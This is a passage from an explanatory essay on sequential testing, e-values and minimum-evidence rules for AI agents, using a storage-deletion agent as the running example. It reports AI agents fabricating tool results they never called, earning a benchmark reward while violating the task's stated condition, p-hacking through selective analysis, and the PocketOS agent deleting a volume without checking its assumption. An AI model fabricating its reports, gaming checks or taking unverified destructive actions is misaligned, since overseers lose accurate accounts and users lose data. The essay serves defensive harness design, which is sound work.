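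Andrew Gelman's comment on Mayo's post fits these results. He accepts that the stopping rule doesn't matter to inference within a model, as long as the rule depends only on observed data. But he says it does matter when checking whether the model is right, and that it affects how much a wrong model distorts the conclusions. An agent can therefore calculate its odds without considering its stopping rule, but a developer who wants to know how often the agent will delete live volumes has to test the checks and the rule together.

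### AI agents that search through analyses

An analyst can also get a false positive by trying several analyses of the same data and reporting the best one. Patra and Jha separate this from monitoring, their term for how often one looks at the data and when one stops. Four studies from 2026 examine AI agents that analyse data. In three, the agents received a fixed set of data, so these studies cover only the choice among analyses. The fourth, a field report from Meta, also covers stopping.

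In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned customers, posts and other units in real databases to treatment or control, where the treatment had no true effect. An agent had ten rounds to look for a good adjustment, a program that uses pre-treatment records to reduce noise in the estimate. After each round it saw the estimated effect and its p-value, and at the end it reported whether the effect was significant. Eleven models did this in 240 experiments each. The paper's models range from small ones such as Qwen3.5-9B to GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K2.6, which newer models have since superseded.

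When the agents searched using the complete data, they reported a false effect in 9.6 to 12.5 per cent of experiments, depending on the model. In a second version, the researchers divided the data into ten batches, and each agent had to commit to its analysis of a batch before seeing the outcomes in it. It could use those outcomes only to improve its analysis of later batches. The rate of false effects fell to between 5.4 and 7.9 per cent.

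The batch version's lower false positive rate came from timing, not from better programs. When He and colleagues reran its programs on the complete data and reported the most significant result, the rate rose again to between 8.8 and 12.1 per cent. Searching explains only part of the excess over 5 per cent. The models' first programs, chosen before they saw any results, already gave false positives 7.5 per cent of the time. Searching raised the average to 11.1 per cent, an increase of about 3.6 points.

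The formulas from He and colleagues give a valid interval after any round chosen beforehand. Stopping at a favourable moment is still unsafe, even if each analysis is fixed in advance. An agent that checked its results after every batch and stopped at the first significant one would bring back the problem that Armitage and his colleagues described.

In Liu (2026), *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, the agents also decided when they had enough evidence. Each received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight series that might predict them, and could use up to 40 calls to run code or try a model. It then said whether its forecast would beat the historical average. In 110 samples, nothing predicted the returns. GPT-6.1 Sol reported that its forecast would beat the average in 16 per cent of these samples, Claude Opus 5.5 in 34 per cent,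 Qwen3-32B in 35 per cent and GPT-6.1 Terra in 44 per cent. A conventional test that corrected for trying several predictors found a false signal in 8 per cent. Qwen3-32B is small and old, and the GPT-6.1 models have also been superseded.

The instructions set no significance level, so these rates don't show that the agents broke a rule. Liu then added one sentence telling the three commercial agents to claim success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5 per cent level, after adjusting for every model they had tried.

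| Agent | False positives without the sentence | False positives with it | Weak signals detected without it | Weak signals detected with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

The GPT-6.1 figures without the sentence come from new runs, so they differ slightly from those above. Both of these models overreacted to the instruction. A conventional test with a 1 per cent false-positive rate would detect about 25 per cent of the weak signals, far more than either model did. Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as a conventional test with a false-positive rate similar to its own, which would detect about 39 per cent.

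A single sentence about earlier research findings also changed the agents' conclusions. When told that prior research pointed to a genuine signal, GPT-6.1 Terra claimed success in 87 per cent of a separate set of samples, compared with 34 per cent when told that success was very unlikely. The other two agents' conclusions shifted in the same direction.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) traced how such beliefs affect an analysis. They gave agents opposing views on four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 for its report. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and GPT-5.4 showed similar gaps, though both have since been superseded.

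On immigration, the gap between the two groups of agents was 72 per cent as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same survey. A smaller gap remained in data shuffled to remove any real relationship. The two groups' results were almost the same in the first round, diverged as the agents chose what to try next, and diverged further when each agent selected its final model.

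For example, two agents each found a small negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The agent with anti-immigration views treated it as a finding. The agent with pro-immigration views suspected that differences between countries had distorted the result, and planned to adjust for them. The suspicion was reasonable, but an agent that looks for flaws only in unwelcome results is using an informal version of optional stopping, because it stops checking when it likes the answer. Reading the final reports would not reveal this. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86 per cent of them, and a majority of human reviewers passed 78 per cent of a sample of 40.

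Meta's engineers encountered both problems. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps staff with A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on randomly chosen users. Tested code produces every number in the agent's reports. Even so, in some sessions the agent suggested removing readings from unfavourable days. Some users also asked it to find any seven-day period with a significant result, and occasionally got one. The conclusion could be unreliable even if every figure was correct, because of which figures were requested.

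Meta now audits completed sessions for searching across metrics or time periods, excluding data afterwards, and extending a running test after seeing its results. The last of these is optional stopping, while the others are problems of choosing among analyses. Daley and colleagues establish that these problems occur, but they don't name the model or report how often the problems happened. None of the four studies measures how much an agent's freedom to stop collecting data adds to its false positives.

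The storage agent could make the selection mistake as well. Suppose it runs four checks and reports only one that came back clear. At least one of the four will be clear for 59 per cent of in-use volumes and 99.8 per cent of unused ones, so the owner should multiply the odds that the volume is unused by only 1.7, not 4. The likelihood principle does not justify omitting the other three checks, because it applies to all the data the agent has seen. If those three found signs of use, the odds given all four results are only 1 to 16.

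## Tests that stay valid whenever the agent stops

An agent may have to stop unexpectedly, for example because it loses access to a log, runs out of budget or hears from the owner. A test is anytime-valid if its error guarantee holds no matter when or why testing stops. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues build such tests out of bets in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (2022).

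### A bet against "in use"

Suppose the agent starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, before every check, bets all of it against the volume being in use. Each report multiplies the stake by its likelihood ratio, which is 4 for a clear report and 1/4 for a sign of use. If the volume is in use, these multipliers average 1, so the agent can't expect to make money. If the volume is unused, they average 3.25. A large stake is therefore evidence that the volume is unused.

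The payoff of such a bet is an e-value. *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2019) compares it to a ticket that costs one dollar. If the hypothesis is true, the ticket pays at most a dollar on average, so a payment of 20 dollars suggests that the hypothesis is wrong.

An e-process is a running record of evidence that is an e-value at whatever point the agent stops. The agent's stake is an example. Let Mₙ be the stake after n reports. If the volume is in use,

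$$\mathbb{E}[M_n \mid \text{first } n-1 \text{ reports}] = M_{n-1}$$

so the average stake stays at 1. Stopping can't raise it, because an agent that stops is in the same position as one that keeps playing but bets nothing.

This limits how often the stake can become large, by the same argument that limited the chance of ever reaching odds of 64 to 1. If the agent stops on reaching 1/α, and gets there with probability q, those runs contribute at least q/α to an average that can't exceed 1. So q can't exceed α:

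$$P(\text{the stake ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \le \alpha$$

This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. For a 5 per cent limit on wrong deletions, the agent may delete the volume once its stake reaches 20. That takes a lead of three clear reports, which brings the stake to 64, so the chance of deleting a volume that is in use is 1/64, or about 1.6 per cent.

### Wald's test without its lower boundary

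Brannath and Fischer (2026) point out in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* that a bet on likelihood ratios is Wald's test without the lower boundary. On an unused volume, the agent needs five checks on average to reach a lead of three, slightly more than the 4.85 in Wald's test.

On an in-use volume, the bet usually has no natural end, so the agent needs some other reason to stop. The guarantee holds whatever that reason is. For example, if the agent gives up as soon as signs of use outnumber signs of disuse by one, it will wrongly delete only 1.2 per cent of in-use volumes, but it will also leave a quarter of the unused ones in place. Giving up early can never add wrong deletions, but Ville's inequality doesn't limit how many unused volumes the agent misses.

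### Choosing a bet when the rates are unknown

The bet is fair only if the agent uses the right rate of clear checks for in-use volumes. On the volume that an accounting job reads once a month, half the checks come back clear, and the average multiplier is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1/4 = 2.125. The stake therefore more than doubles on average with each check, even though the volume is in use.

The remedy is again to define "in use" by the least visible use worth protecting. A clear report then multiplies the stake by 1.6, and a sign of use multiplies it by 0.4. If checks come back clear at a rate r, the average multiplier is 0.4 + 1.2r, which is at most 1 whenever r is at most one half. The 5 per cent limit therefore holds for each in-use volume whose checks come back clear no more than half the time, whereas a Bayesian prior over miss rates protects these volumes only on average. For some hypotheses,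 no single bet works against every version. The agent can then bet separately against each version and use the smallest of the resulting stakes as the evidence.

The agent may also not know how often checks on unused volumes come back clear, but a wrong guess doesn't weaken the guarantee. If the agent guesses a rate q, it multiplies its stake by q/0.2 after a clear report and by (1 − q)/0.8 after a sign of use. On an in-use volume, these multipliers average q + (1 − q) = 1 for any q. A poor guess only makes the stake grow more slowly when the volume is unused.

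The agent can limit that loss by dividing its stake among several guesses, a method statisticians call a mixture. Suppose it puts half on a rate of 80 per cent and half on 50 per cent. After three clear reports the halves have multiplied by 64 and 15.6, so the total is 39.8, still above 20. If the true rate for an unused volume is 50 per cent, the first half has no steady tendency to grow, but the second typically grows by about a quarter per check. The total is always at least half of what the agent would have had by putting its whole stake on the better guess.

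The agent can also adapt its bet, using the reports so far to estimate q before each new check. After a few clear reports, it might estimate q at exactly 100 per cent, which it should avoid. A bet based on that estimate multiplies the stake by 5 after a clear report and by zero after a sign of use. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm", because an agent whose stake reaches zero can never recover, however strong the later evidence.

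The all-or-nothing bet has a higher average multiplier on an unused volume than the likelihood-ratio bet, 4 instead of 3.25, and two clear reports bring its stake to 25, enough to delete. But it loses the whole stake at any sign of use. That happens in the first two checks for 36 per cent of unused volumes, and the agent can then never delete them. The likelihood-ratio bet keeps part of the stake after a sign of use, so later clear reports can build it up again. Among all fair bets, it gives the highest average logarithm of the stake, which determines how fast the stake grows over many rounds.

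### Multiplying and averaging the evidence

An agent may multiply e-values from different checks if each bet is fair given the results so far. Independent checks meet this condition, but four checks that read the same stale index do not.

If the agent doesn't know how its checks depend on one another, it can average their e-values. An average of quantities whose means are at most 1 also has a mean of at most 1, whatever the dependence, provided the agent fixes the weights beforehand. Suppose four clear reports from the stale index each have an e-value of 4. Their product is 256, which overstates the evidence, but their average is 4, which is correct. The drawback is that four independent clear reports would also average 4, so averaging loses most of the evidence when the checks are independent.

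Multiplying e-values also lets one investigation continue another. Grünwald and colleagues imagine a medical trial that ends with an e-value of 18, promising enough for another group to run a second trial. The second group can multiply its e-value by 18, even though it only ran the trial because of the first result. It can also choose a different bet. *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) applies this to clinical trials that test the same null hypothesis against different alternatives.

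An agent that reaches its cap with a stake of 16 can likewise pass it to another agent, which needs one more clear report to reach 64. But the second agent must also accept a low stake. Suppose agents abandon a volume whenever signs of use outnumber clear reports by three, and a new agent starts again from 1. Each attempt on an in-use volume has a 1/65 chance of ending in deletion, and the chance of a deletion within twenty attempts is 27 per cent. A harness can prevent these restarts by storing the stake with the volume instead of in the agent's context.

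### Intervals that hold at every look

The same method gives estimates as well as tests. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define a confidence sequence as a series of confidence intervals that is valid at all times together. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) locates the difference from ordinary intervals in the position of "for all t". Let θ be the true value and Cₜ the interval after t observations:

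$$\text{ordinary interval: for all } t,\quad P(\theta \in C_t) \ge 0.95$$

$$\text{confidence sequence:}\quad P(\text{for all } t,\ \theta \in C_t) \ge 0.95$$

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals with a 95 per cent chance that every one of them contains the true value. Ordinary intervals each have a 95 per cent chance individually, but somebody who looks at all of them will eventually see one that misses.

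To build one, imagine a separate bet against every possible value of θ. The interval contains the values against which the stake hasn't reached 1/α. For the mean of observations with a known standard deviation σ and a normal distribution, Ramdas and colleagues give the formula

$$\bar{x}_t \pm \sigma\sqrt{\frac{t\rho^2+1}{t^2\rho^2}\,\ln\frac{t\rho^2+1}{\alpha^2}}$$

Here x̄ₜ is the average so far, and the developer chooses ρ before seeing the data. With σ and ρ both set to 1 and α at 0.05, the intervals compare as follows.

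| Observations | Ordinary 95% interval | 95% confidence sequence | Ratio of widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.620 | ±0.961 | 1.55 |
| 100 | ±0.196 | ±0.327 | 1.67 |
| 1,000 | ±0.062 | ±0.114 | 1.83 |

The sequence needs just over 300 observations to match the precision of an ordinary interval with 100. Changing ρ changes the sample size at which the sequence is most precise. With ρ at 0.09, the margin at 1,000 observations falls to 0.096, but the margin at 10 observations rises to 2.85.

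A developer can use a confidence sequence to estimate how often the agent's check reports an in-use volume as clear, testing one volume at a time and stopping once the estimate is precise enough. Because each result is either clear or not, the formula holds with σ set to one half. If 200 of 1,000 checks on different in-use volumes come back clear, the estimated rate is 20 per cent, give or take 5.7 percentage points. To allow for this uncertainty, the agent could bet against a rate of 25.7 per cent instead of 20, which lowers the multiplier for a clear report from 4 to 3.1. Three clear reports in a row would still bring the stake past 20. There is a separate chance of up to 5 per cent that the interval misses the true rate.

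### Planning the looks instead

Medical researchers usually handle repeated looks at the data with a group-sequential design, such as Pocock's five tests at 1.58 per cent each. These designs typically fix the final sample size and the times of the looks in advance, and can then use the whole permitted error rate. Adaptive designs let researchers change the rest of a trial after seeing interim results.

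Brannath and Fischer prove that adaptive designs and tests based on e-values are formally equivalent, since each can be rewritten as the other. The two methods differ in how they use the permitted error rate. In betting terms, an adaptive design ends with a stake of either 1/α or zero. The all-or-nothing bet on the storage volume works in much the same way. An agent using it wrongly deletes 4 per cent of in-use volumes, close to the 5 per cent limit, and has no stake left to continue with if the bet fails. An agent using the likelihood-ratio bet wrongly deletes only 1.6 per cent, but if it stops with a stake of 16 it can resume later.

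At a fixed sample size, the best conventional test detects more real effects than an anytime-valid test. But an anytime-valid test can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, and Ramdas and colleagues report that its average sample is then about the same size as a conventional test's, or smaller. Planned looks make sense when a developer controls how many checks the agent will run. For an agent that may halt unexpectedly and resume the next day, the flexibility of an anytime-valid test is probably worth some loss of precision.

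### What a valid test leaves open

A valid test limits false alarms but may still be useless. An agent that never bets keeps its stake at 1 forever, which satisfies the definition of an e-process, but it never deletes anything. The agent also needs enough power, meaning a good chance of detecting that an unused volume is unused, and this requires informative checks and a sensible bet.

The 5 per cent limit also doesn't determine the right action. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, separate the validity of the evidence from the decision about where to set the threshold. Ville's inequality limits the error rate at any threshold, but the best threshold depends on the prior and the losses. For a simple choice between deleting and leaving the volume, the stake should reach

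$$\frac{P(\text{in use})}{P(\text{unused})} \times \frac{L_1}{L_2}$$

With an even prior and losses of 99 and 1, the likelihood ratio needed to act is 99, which takes a lead of four. If only one volume in 17 is unused, the ratio needed is 1,584, which takes a lead of six. In both cases, an agent with a lead of three should leave the volume alone, even though it has rejected "in use" at the 5 per cent level.

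The test is also invalid if the agent chooses its bet after seeing the result. Suppose the agent can buy one of two tickets before each check. One multiplies the stake by 5 after a clear report, the other multiplies it by 1.25 after a sign of use, and each pays nothing otherwise. Both bets are fair if the volume is in use. But an agent that chooses its ticket after seeing the report wins every time, and its stake reaches 20 within 14 checks even if every report is a sign of use. Ramdas and colleagues call this kind of abuse "e-hacking", which also includes trying many betting strategies on the same data and reporting only the one that earned the most.

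A harness can prevent this for the storage agent by fixing the multipliers in code and recording every report. Preventing it is much harder when the agent designs its own tests.

### Agents that test hypotheses with e-values

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built POPPER, a system in which language models design the tests. A user supplies a hypothesis, such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2". One agent proposes a measurable consequence, and a separate model call checks that it is relevant. A second agent then writes and runs code to test that consequence on existing data, which produces a p-value. POPPER tries to reject the null hypothesis that the claimed relationship doesn't exist.

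POPPER turns each p-value into an e-value with a standard formula, e = κp^(κ−1), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. The published example fits κ = 1/2, which gives e = 1/(2√p). If the null hypothesis is true and p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the e-value averages 1. POPPER multiplies the e-values and accepts the user's hypothesis if the product reaches 1/α, which is 10 for the 10 per cent error limit in the main experiments.

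In the ZAP70 example, a test of physical interactions between proteins gave a p-value of 1, which cut the stake to 0.5. A test of whether the gene's activity rises and falls with that of related genes gave 0.0088 and raised the stake to 2.67. The third test produced no p-value. A test of rare genetic variants then gave 0.00047 and raised the stake to 30.78, which is what the total would be if the failed test counted as a p-value of 1. The conversion from p-values to stakes is demanding, since a single test would need a p-value of 0.0025 to reach 10.

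Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on 86 hypotheses from DiscoveryBench, a collection based on published research in several fields, and on two sets of hypotheses about genes. They created false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of the data. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since superseded, and let it run up to three tests per hypothesis on DiscoveryBench and five on the gene sets. Each cell below gives the share of false hypotheses that a method accepted, followed by the share of true hypotheses it accepted.

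| Method | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 genes | Interferon-gamma genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% / 63.8% | 8.2% / 58.0% | 8.5% / 59.1% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4% / 61.0% | 34.0% / 89.7% | 30.0% / 71.7% |
| Fisher's method for combining p-values | 31.1% / 74.1% | 26.4% / 80.0% | 17.3% / 65.0% |
| Model estimates the likelihood ratio itself | 15.2% / 42.8% | 1.6% / 18.5% | 18.0% / 35.7% |
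| ReAct, a general-purpose coding agent | 7.8% / 38.3% | 0% / 1.0% | 0% / 2.0% |

POPPER stayed at or near the 10 per cent limit and still accepted most of the true hypotheses. Fisher's method assumes independent p-values and a fixed number of tests, and it accepted far too many false hypotheses. The coding agent made few false claims about genes because it accepted almost no hypotheses about them.

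POPPER's guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- If the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every smaller test must be true as well.
- Each e-value must be fair given the data already used, so the agents must choose a test before seeing the data it will use.
- The decision to stop may depend only on the evidence so far.

The relevance check is meant to protect the first assumption, and the gene results without the check show how important that is. An agent that tests something irrelevant may find a real effect that has no bearing on the main hypothesis. The check is also fallible. On a sample of 90 proposed tests, the model rated 85 per cent as strongly implied by the hypothesis, while human raters passed 77 per cent.

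To meet the second assumption, Huang and colleagues let the design agent see the names of tables and columns but not the values. But the agent that runs the test sees the values and picks a statistical test to suit their distribution. If it tries several tests and keeps the most favourable p-value, the e-value is no longer fair. The models may also have read about the findings during training, which would break the requirement that their training be independent of the data.

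The choice of model matters as much as the formula. POPPER accepted 78 per cent of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and now superseded model, but 3.1 per cent with OpenAI's o1. The formula was the same in both cases, but it can't correct invalid p-values. Huang and colleagues found that misinterpreted p-values were the most common cause of POPPER's failures, at 35.9 per cent. POPPER's error rates may also be higher in practice than those measured, because shuffled data contain few real relationships for an irrelevant test to find.

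### Deciding when an answer has enough support

*Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) uses a similar method to decide when a model should stop writing an answer. For each token, the system compares the probability from the full model with the probability from a weakened version, called a skeleton, such as the same model without the documents it retrieved. The "information lift" is the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, with negative values set to zero and large ones capped. The system bets on this lift and stops the answer when the stake passes a threshold, initially 16.4 for a 10 per cent error target.

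The researchers counted a stop as premature if the text ended mid-sentence or the model would have changed its answer if it had continued. They compared the system with two simpler rules, using GPT-4 on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K.

| Rule for stopping | Average tokens | Premature stops | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unchanged at two sentence ends in a row | 96.8 | 14.2% | 73.4% |
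| Calculator confirms the answer | 118.4 | 8.9% | 89.2% |
| Information lift | 84.3 | 8.3% | 76.8% |

A simpler e-value rule needed 107.6 tokens. Premature stops also stayed below 10 per cent with GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, though newer models have replaced all of these. The saving in tokens came with far fewer correct answers than the calculator rule produced, and about the same rate of premature stops.

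The formal guarantee is weaker than it appears. A proper bet against the hypothesis "the average lift is at most m" subtracts m from each observation, but this system subtracts a running estimate of the average lift. If that estimate were accurate, the bet would be fair for every answer, well supported or not, and the stake would reach the threshold on at most a tenth of them. So if the system routinely stops answers early, much of the stake's growth must come from errors in the estimates. Shihab and colleagues inflate some of the estimates as a precaution and check the result by experiment. Without the inflation, 12.4 per cent of stops were premature, above the target. The rule is therefore best judged by its measured error rates, which may change with a new model or task.

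A developer could also invalidate the guarantee by trying several skeletons and keeping the one that gives the most lift, since the skeleton must be fixed beforehand. Even with a fixed skeleton, high lift is weak evidence that an answer is correct. The full model generated the answer, so on average it will assign the words a higher probability than the skeleton does, whether or not they are correct. Between 13.2 and 22.7 per cent of high-lift answers were wrong, depending on the benchmark.

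Shihab and colleagues recommend a gate that lets the model stop only at the end of a sentence and only after a simple check, such as a calculation or a comparison with the retrieved documents. Across three benchmarks, the gate reduced the share of high-lift answers that were wrong from 18.5 to 10.9 per cent and added about seven tokens per answer. A gate that can only delay stopping never weakens an anytime-valid guarantee. The storage agent can therefore be required to meet another condition before deleting a volume whose stake has reached 20, and the 5 per cent limit still holds because the condition can only delay or prevent the deletion.

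## Requiring a minimum of evidence before an action

A minimum evidence requirement helps guard against the storage agent miscalculating its odds. If the agent calculates them correctly, the threshold of 99 to 1 already keeps it from deleting a volume until the evidence is strong enough.

One way it can go wrong is through a bad prior. Let O₀ be the starting odds, O* the odds required to act, and Λ the strongest likelihood ratio that any one check can supply. After n independent checks that all agree, the odds are at most O₀Λⁿ, so the agent needs

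$$n \ge \frac{\log(O^*/O_0)}{\log \Lambda}$$

With required odds of 99 to 1, even starting odds and reports worth 4, the formula gives 3.3, which means four checks.

Now suppose the agent starts with odds of 9 to 1 that a volume is unused, perhaps because its name looks like a leftover from a test, when half of such volumes are in use. Two clear reports raise the odds to 144 to 1, so the agent deletes the volume, 99.3 per cent sure that it is unused. Starting from the correct even odds, the same two reports support only 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. Among the 10,000 volumes in the earlier table, an agent that deletes whenever its first two reports are clear deletes 200 that are in use. Its average loss is 2.16 per volume, more than four times what it would lose by never deleting anything. If it must get four clear reports before deleting, it deletes only 8 that are in use.

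The developer sets this minimum in advance, using starting odds they can defend, such as the share of volumes that past audits found to be unused, rather than the agent's own opinion. The minimum also keeps an agent that overrates its checks from acting too early. Starting from even odds, an agent that multiplies the odds by 10 instead of 4 for each clear report would reach 100 to 1 after two reports. The minimum doesn't delay an agent that starts at even odds and calculates correctly, because that agent needs four reports to reach 99 to 1 anyway.

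The developer's starting odds can also be wrong. If only one volume in 17 is unused, the formula gives six checks instead of four. The formula also assumes that every report agrees. Four checks that produce three clear reports and one sign of use raise even odds only to 16 to 1, so the agent still needs its threshold.

*Bayesian Updating and Sequential Testing* (Balayla, 2020) derives the same formula for repeated medical screening tests. Suppose a positive result is about 7.4 times as likely in someone with a disease as in someone without it. To be 99 per cent sure of the diagnosis, a doctor needs three positive results in a row if 20 per cent of similar patients have the disease, and five if 2 per cent do. Because repeated results from the same test may not be independent, Balayla recommends using a different test where one exists.

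### The balance and the weight of evidence

In *A Treatise on Probability*, the economist Keynes (1921) distinguished an argument's probability, which depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, from its weight, which depends on how much relevant evidence there is. A relevant new fact may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight.

Keynes gives the example of two urns, one with equal numbers of black and white balls and the other with an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half for both, but that figure has more weight for the first urn. The difference matters when there is new evidence. If every proportion in the second urn is equally likely, drawing a white ball and putting it back raises the probability that the next ball is white to two thirds. For the first urn, the probability stays at one half.

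Keynes did "not feel sure" that weight had much practical significance. It has none in the simple storage model, where an agent at even odds should respond to the next report in the same way whether it has seen no reports or five clear reports and five signs of use. Weight matters when the prior is doubtful. The agent that deleted a volume at 144 to 1 got a factor of 9 from its prior and only 16 from examining the volume. If it had needed four clear reports before deleting, examining the volume would have supplied a factor of 256.

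Keynes also saw no clear principle for deciding when to stop gathering evidence. An agent can decide by the value of the next check, but only if it knows the probabilities and losses. Feduzi (2010), in *On Keynes's conception of the weight of evidence*, calls this decision the "stopping problem" and argues that people often settle it by judging how complete their information is. To judge that, they need some idea of what they don't know.

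A written list of required facts makes it easier to check whether an agent has enough evidence to act. If the list has five facts and the agent has established three, two are missing, however confident the agent is. *The Burdens of Proof* (2016), a book on legal proof, argues that the weight of evidence, meaning how complete it is, need not be just one factor in an overall judgement. Keeping the minimum evidence separate from the probability threshold applies the same idea, because a high probability then can't make up for a missing fact. But the list can't catch gaps that its author didn't think of.

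### What a minimum can consist of

A developer can define the minimum in several ways. Each catches a different error, but an agent can technically meet any of them without having the evidence the requirement is meant to ensure.

| Minimum | Error it catches | How an agent can meet it in form only |
|---|---|---|
| A number of checks | Acting on a prior or on one lucky report | Repeating a check, running irrelevant ones, or reporting checks it never ran |
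| Independent sources | Counting copies as separate evidence | Citing pages that share a hidden origin, or that are false |
| Named facts | Checking a lot but missing the fact that matters | Recording a mistaken judgement as an established fact |
| A passed test | Assuming that something works | Citing an old test, or one that misses the requirement |

A minimum number of checks is the easiest requirement to fake. *Qwen3 Fabricates Tool Results and Ignores Safety Contracts* describes 148 experiments with five models, in which Qwen3 claimed to have used tools it had not called. The Llama models and Kimi K2 passed, and newer models have superseded all of these. A harness can prevent this by counting the tool calls in its own record, but the calls may still be irrelevant. For example, four checks on a storage volume's size, age, name and region would reveal little about whether anyone uses it.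 *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) rates checking on a scale from 0, for independent, targeted checks that change what the agent does, to 5, for no checking. Checks unrelated to the main risk score 3, and "ceremonial" ones score 4.

Requiring independent sources guards against repetition, such as four reports from the same stale index, but it doesn't ensure that the sources are true. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) describes agents facing questions that nobody can answer, such as whether an asset will close higher. A panel of invented data moved them towards acting as much as a panel of true data did.

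Naming the facts is usually better, because the developer can choose the ones the action depends on. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to cancel a reservation under a certain name. The request assumes that only one reservation fits. If a search finds two, the agent should open the second one or ask which the user means. It may cancel once it has seen that only one fits, the user has answered, or it has disclosed its doubt while the cancellation can still be reversed. At PocketOS, the equivalent assumption was that only the staging environment used the volume, and the agent, by its own account, never checked this.

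In *PRIME*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) tested a system that requires specific facts before it reaches a conclusion. Before checking begins, the system fixes which combinations of facts would justify each conclusion. For example, a company might accept a report of a software vulnerability if it has a description, plus either a severity rating and a reviewed advisory or a link to a published advisory. The system's harness records the result of every check and blocks any conclusion that lacks a complete combination.

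The experiment used 480 tasks based on public records, mainly with Qwen2.5-32B, an old open-weight model. When the model was given the rules and its own results but the harness did not enforce the rules, it reported unjustified conclusions on 26.7 per cent of tasks. With enforcement it reported none, but this result was guaranteed because the benchmark judged conclusions by the same rules that the harness enforced.

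When the harness only blocked actions, the system scored 30.1 out of 100 for useful conclusions, because the model often drew weaker conclusions than the records could support. The score rose to 45.5 when the harness also listed the missing facts for the model, and to 59.2, the highest score possible on these tasks, when the harness ran the remaining checks itself. A harness that blocks an action should therefore also tell the agent what evidence is missing.

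The system can still accept mistaken judgements. In another 240 tasks, the model had to judge some facts from text, and the system reported unsupported conclusions in 4.6 per cent of the tasks. Requiring a second, agreeing judgement reduced this to 0.8 per cent. The rules can also be incomplete. When Khosravi and Huo had a model write rules from an American regulation on reporting clinical trials, it left out certain deadline extensions. Of the 70 unsupported conclusions that followed, 55 involved trials with a filed certification, which can extend the deadline.

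A passed test can be the strongest requirement when the test is recent and relevant. *Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) treats a coding agent's "tested" or "DONE" as a claim until it is supported by fresh evidence that matches the current version of the code. Even then, the evidence does not prove the program correct. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a solution that earned a benchmark's reward while violating the acceptance condition printed in the task. For the storage volume, restoring its latest backup in another location would be a good test. A note that backups exist would not be enough, since PocketOS lost the backups that Railway kept with the volume.

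### Evidence-Carrying Termination

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, built a system that makes an agent show its evidence for every required claim before it can finish. The system, Evidence-Carrying Termination, has four parts:

1. **Contract.** The contract lists the claims the agent must support, the entities and dates the evidence must cover, the number of records needed and the calculations allowed. The agent can't write or change it. For the storage volume, one required claim could be the number of reads in the past 90 days across staging and production.
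2. **Ledger.** The harness records a receipt for each tool call. The receipt shows whether the call succeeded and what it covered, and includes hashes, short digital fingerprints that reveal any later change to the data.
3. **Certificate.** When the agent wants to finish, it submits a value for each claim, the receipts that support it and the calculation that connects them. For example, it might submit "0 reads" as the sum of the figures in two receipts.
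4. **Replay.** An ordinary program, with no language model in it, checks that the certificate matches the ledger and that no required claim is missing. It confirms that each receipt exists, records a successful call and covers the right things, then repeats the calculation. If anything fails, the agent must continue, and it receives the reasons.

An agent that cited only a staging log would fail because the contract also requires production data. Liu applied the procedure when an agent declared its task complete, but a harness could also apply it to a delete command.

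In the first experiment, Liu took 36 synthetic tasks, such as looking up a value or comparing two periods, and introduced eight kinds of fault into each, including a missing claim, evidence about the wrong entity and a reference to a receipt that didn't exist. This gave 288 cases in which the agent should not have finished. The main comparison was with a critic, an existing program that decides whether an agent is done.

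The second experiment used live runs on 22 new tasks. Each method had 66 runs that started with incomplete evidence and 66 that started with enough. The main comparison was with the critic plus its controller, which tries once to recover when the agent is stuck. A third method had a language model read the full record and decide.

| Method | Faulty cases accepted (of 288) | Sound cases refused (of 36) | Live runs ended too early without support (of 66) | Live runs completed with support (of 132) |
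|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 252 | 0 | 47 | 84 |
| Critic with controller | not tested | not tested | 40 | 92 |
| Model reading the full record | 56 | 18 | 18 | 64 |
| Evidence-Carrying Termination | 0 | 0 | 0 | 97 |

The result of 0 against 252 reflects the weakness of the critic more than the difficulty of the problem. The critic settled all these cases with simple built-in rules, without calling a model, and did no better than accepting the agent's word that it was finished. Liu also chose faults that matched the obligations in the contract, which favours a system built to check those obligations. Another method, which had access to the correct answers, still accepted 144 faulty cases, presumably because the answers were right but the evidence for them was not.

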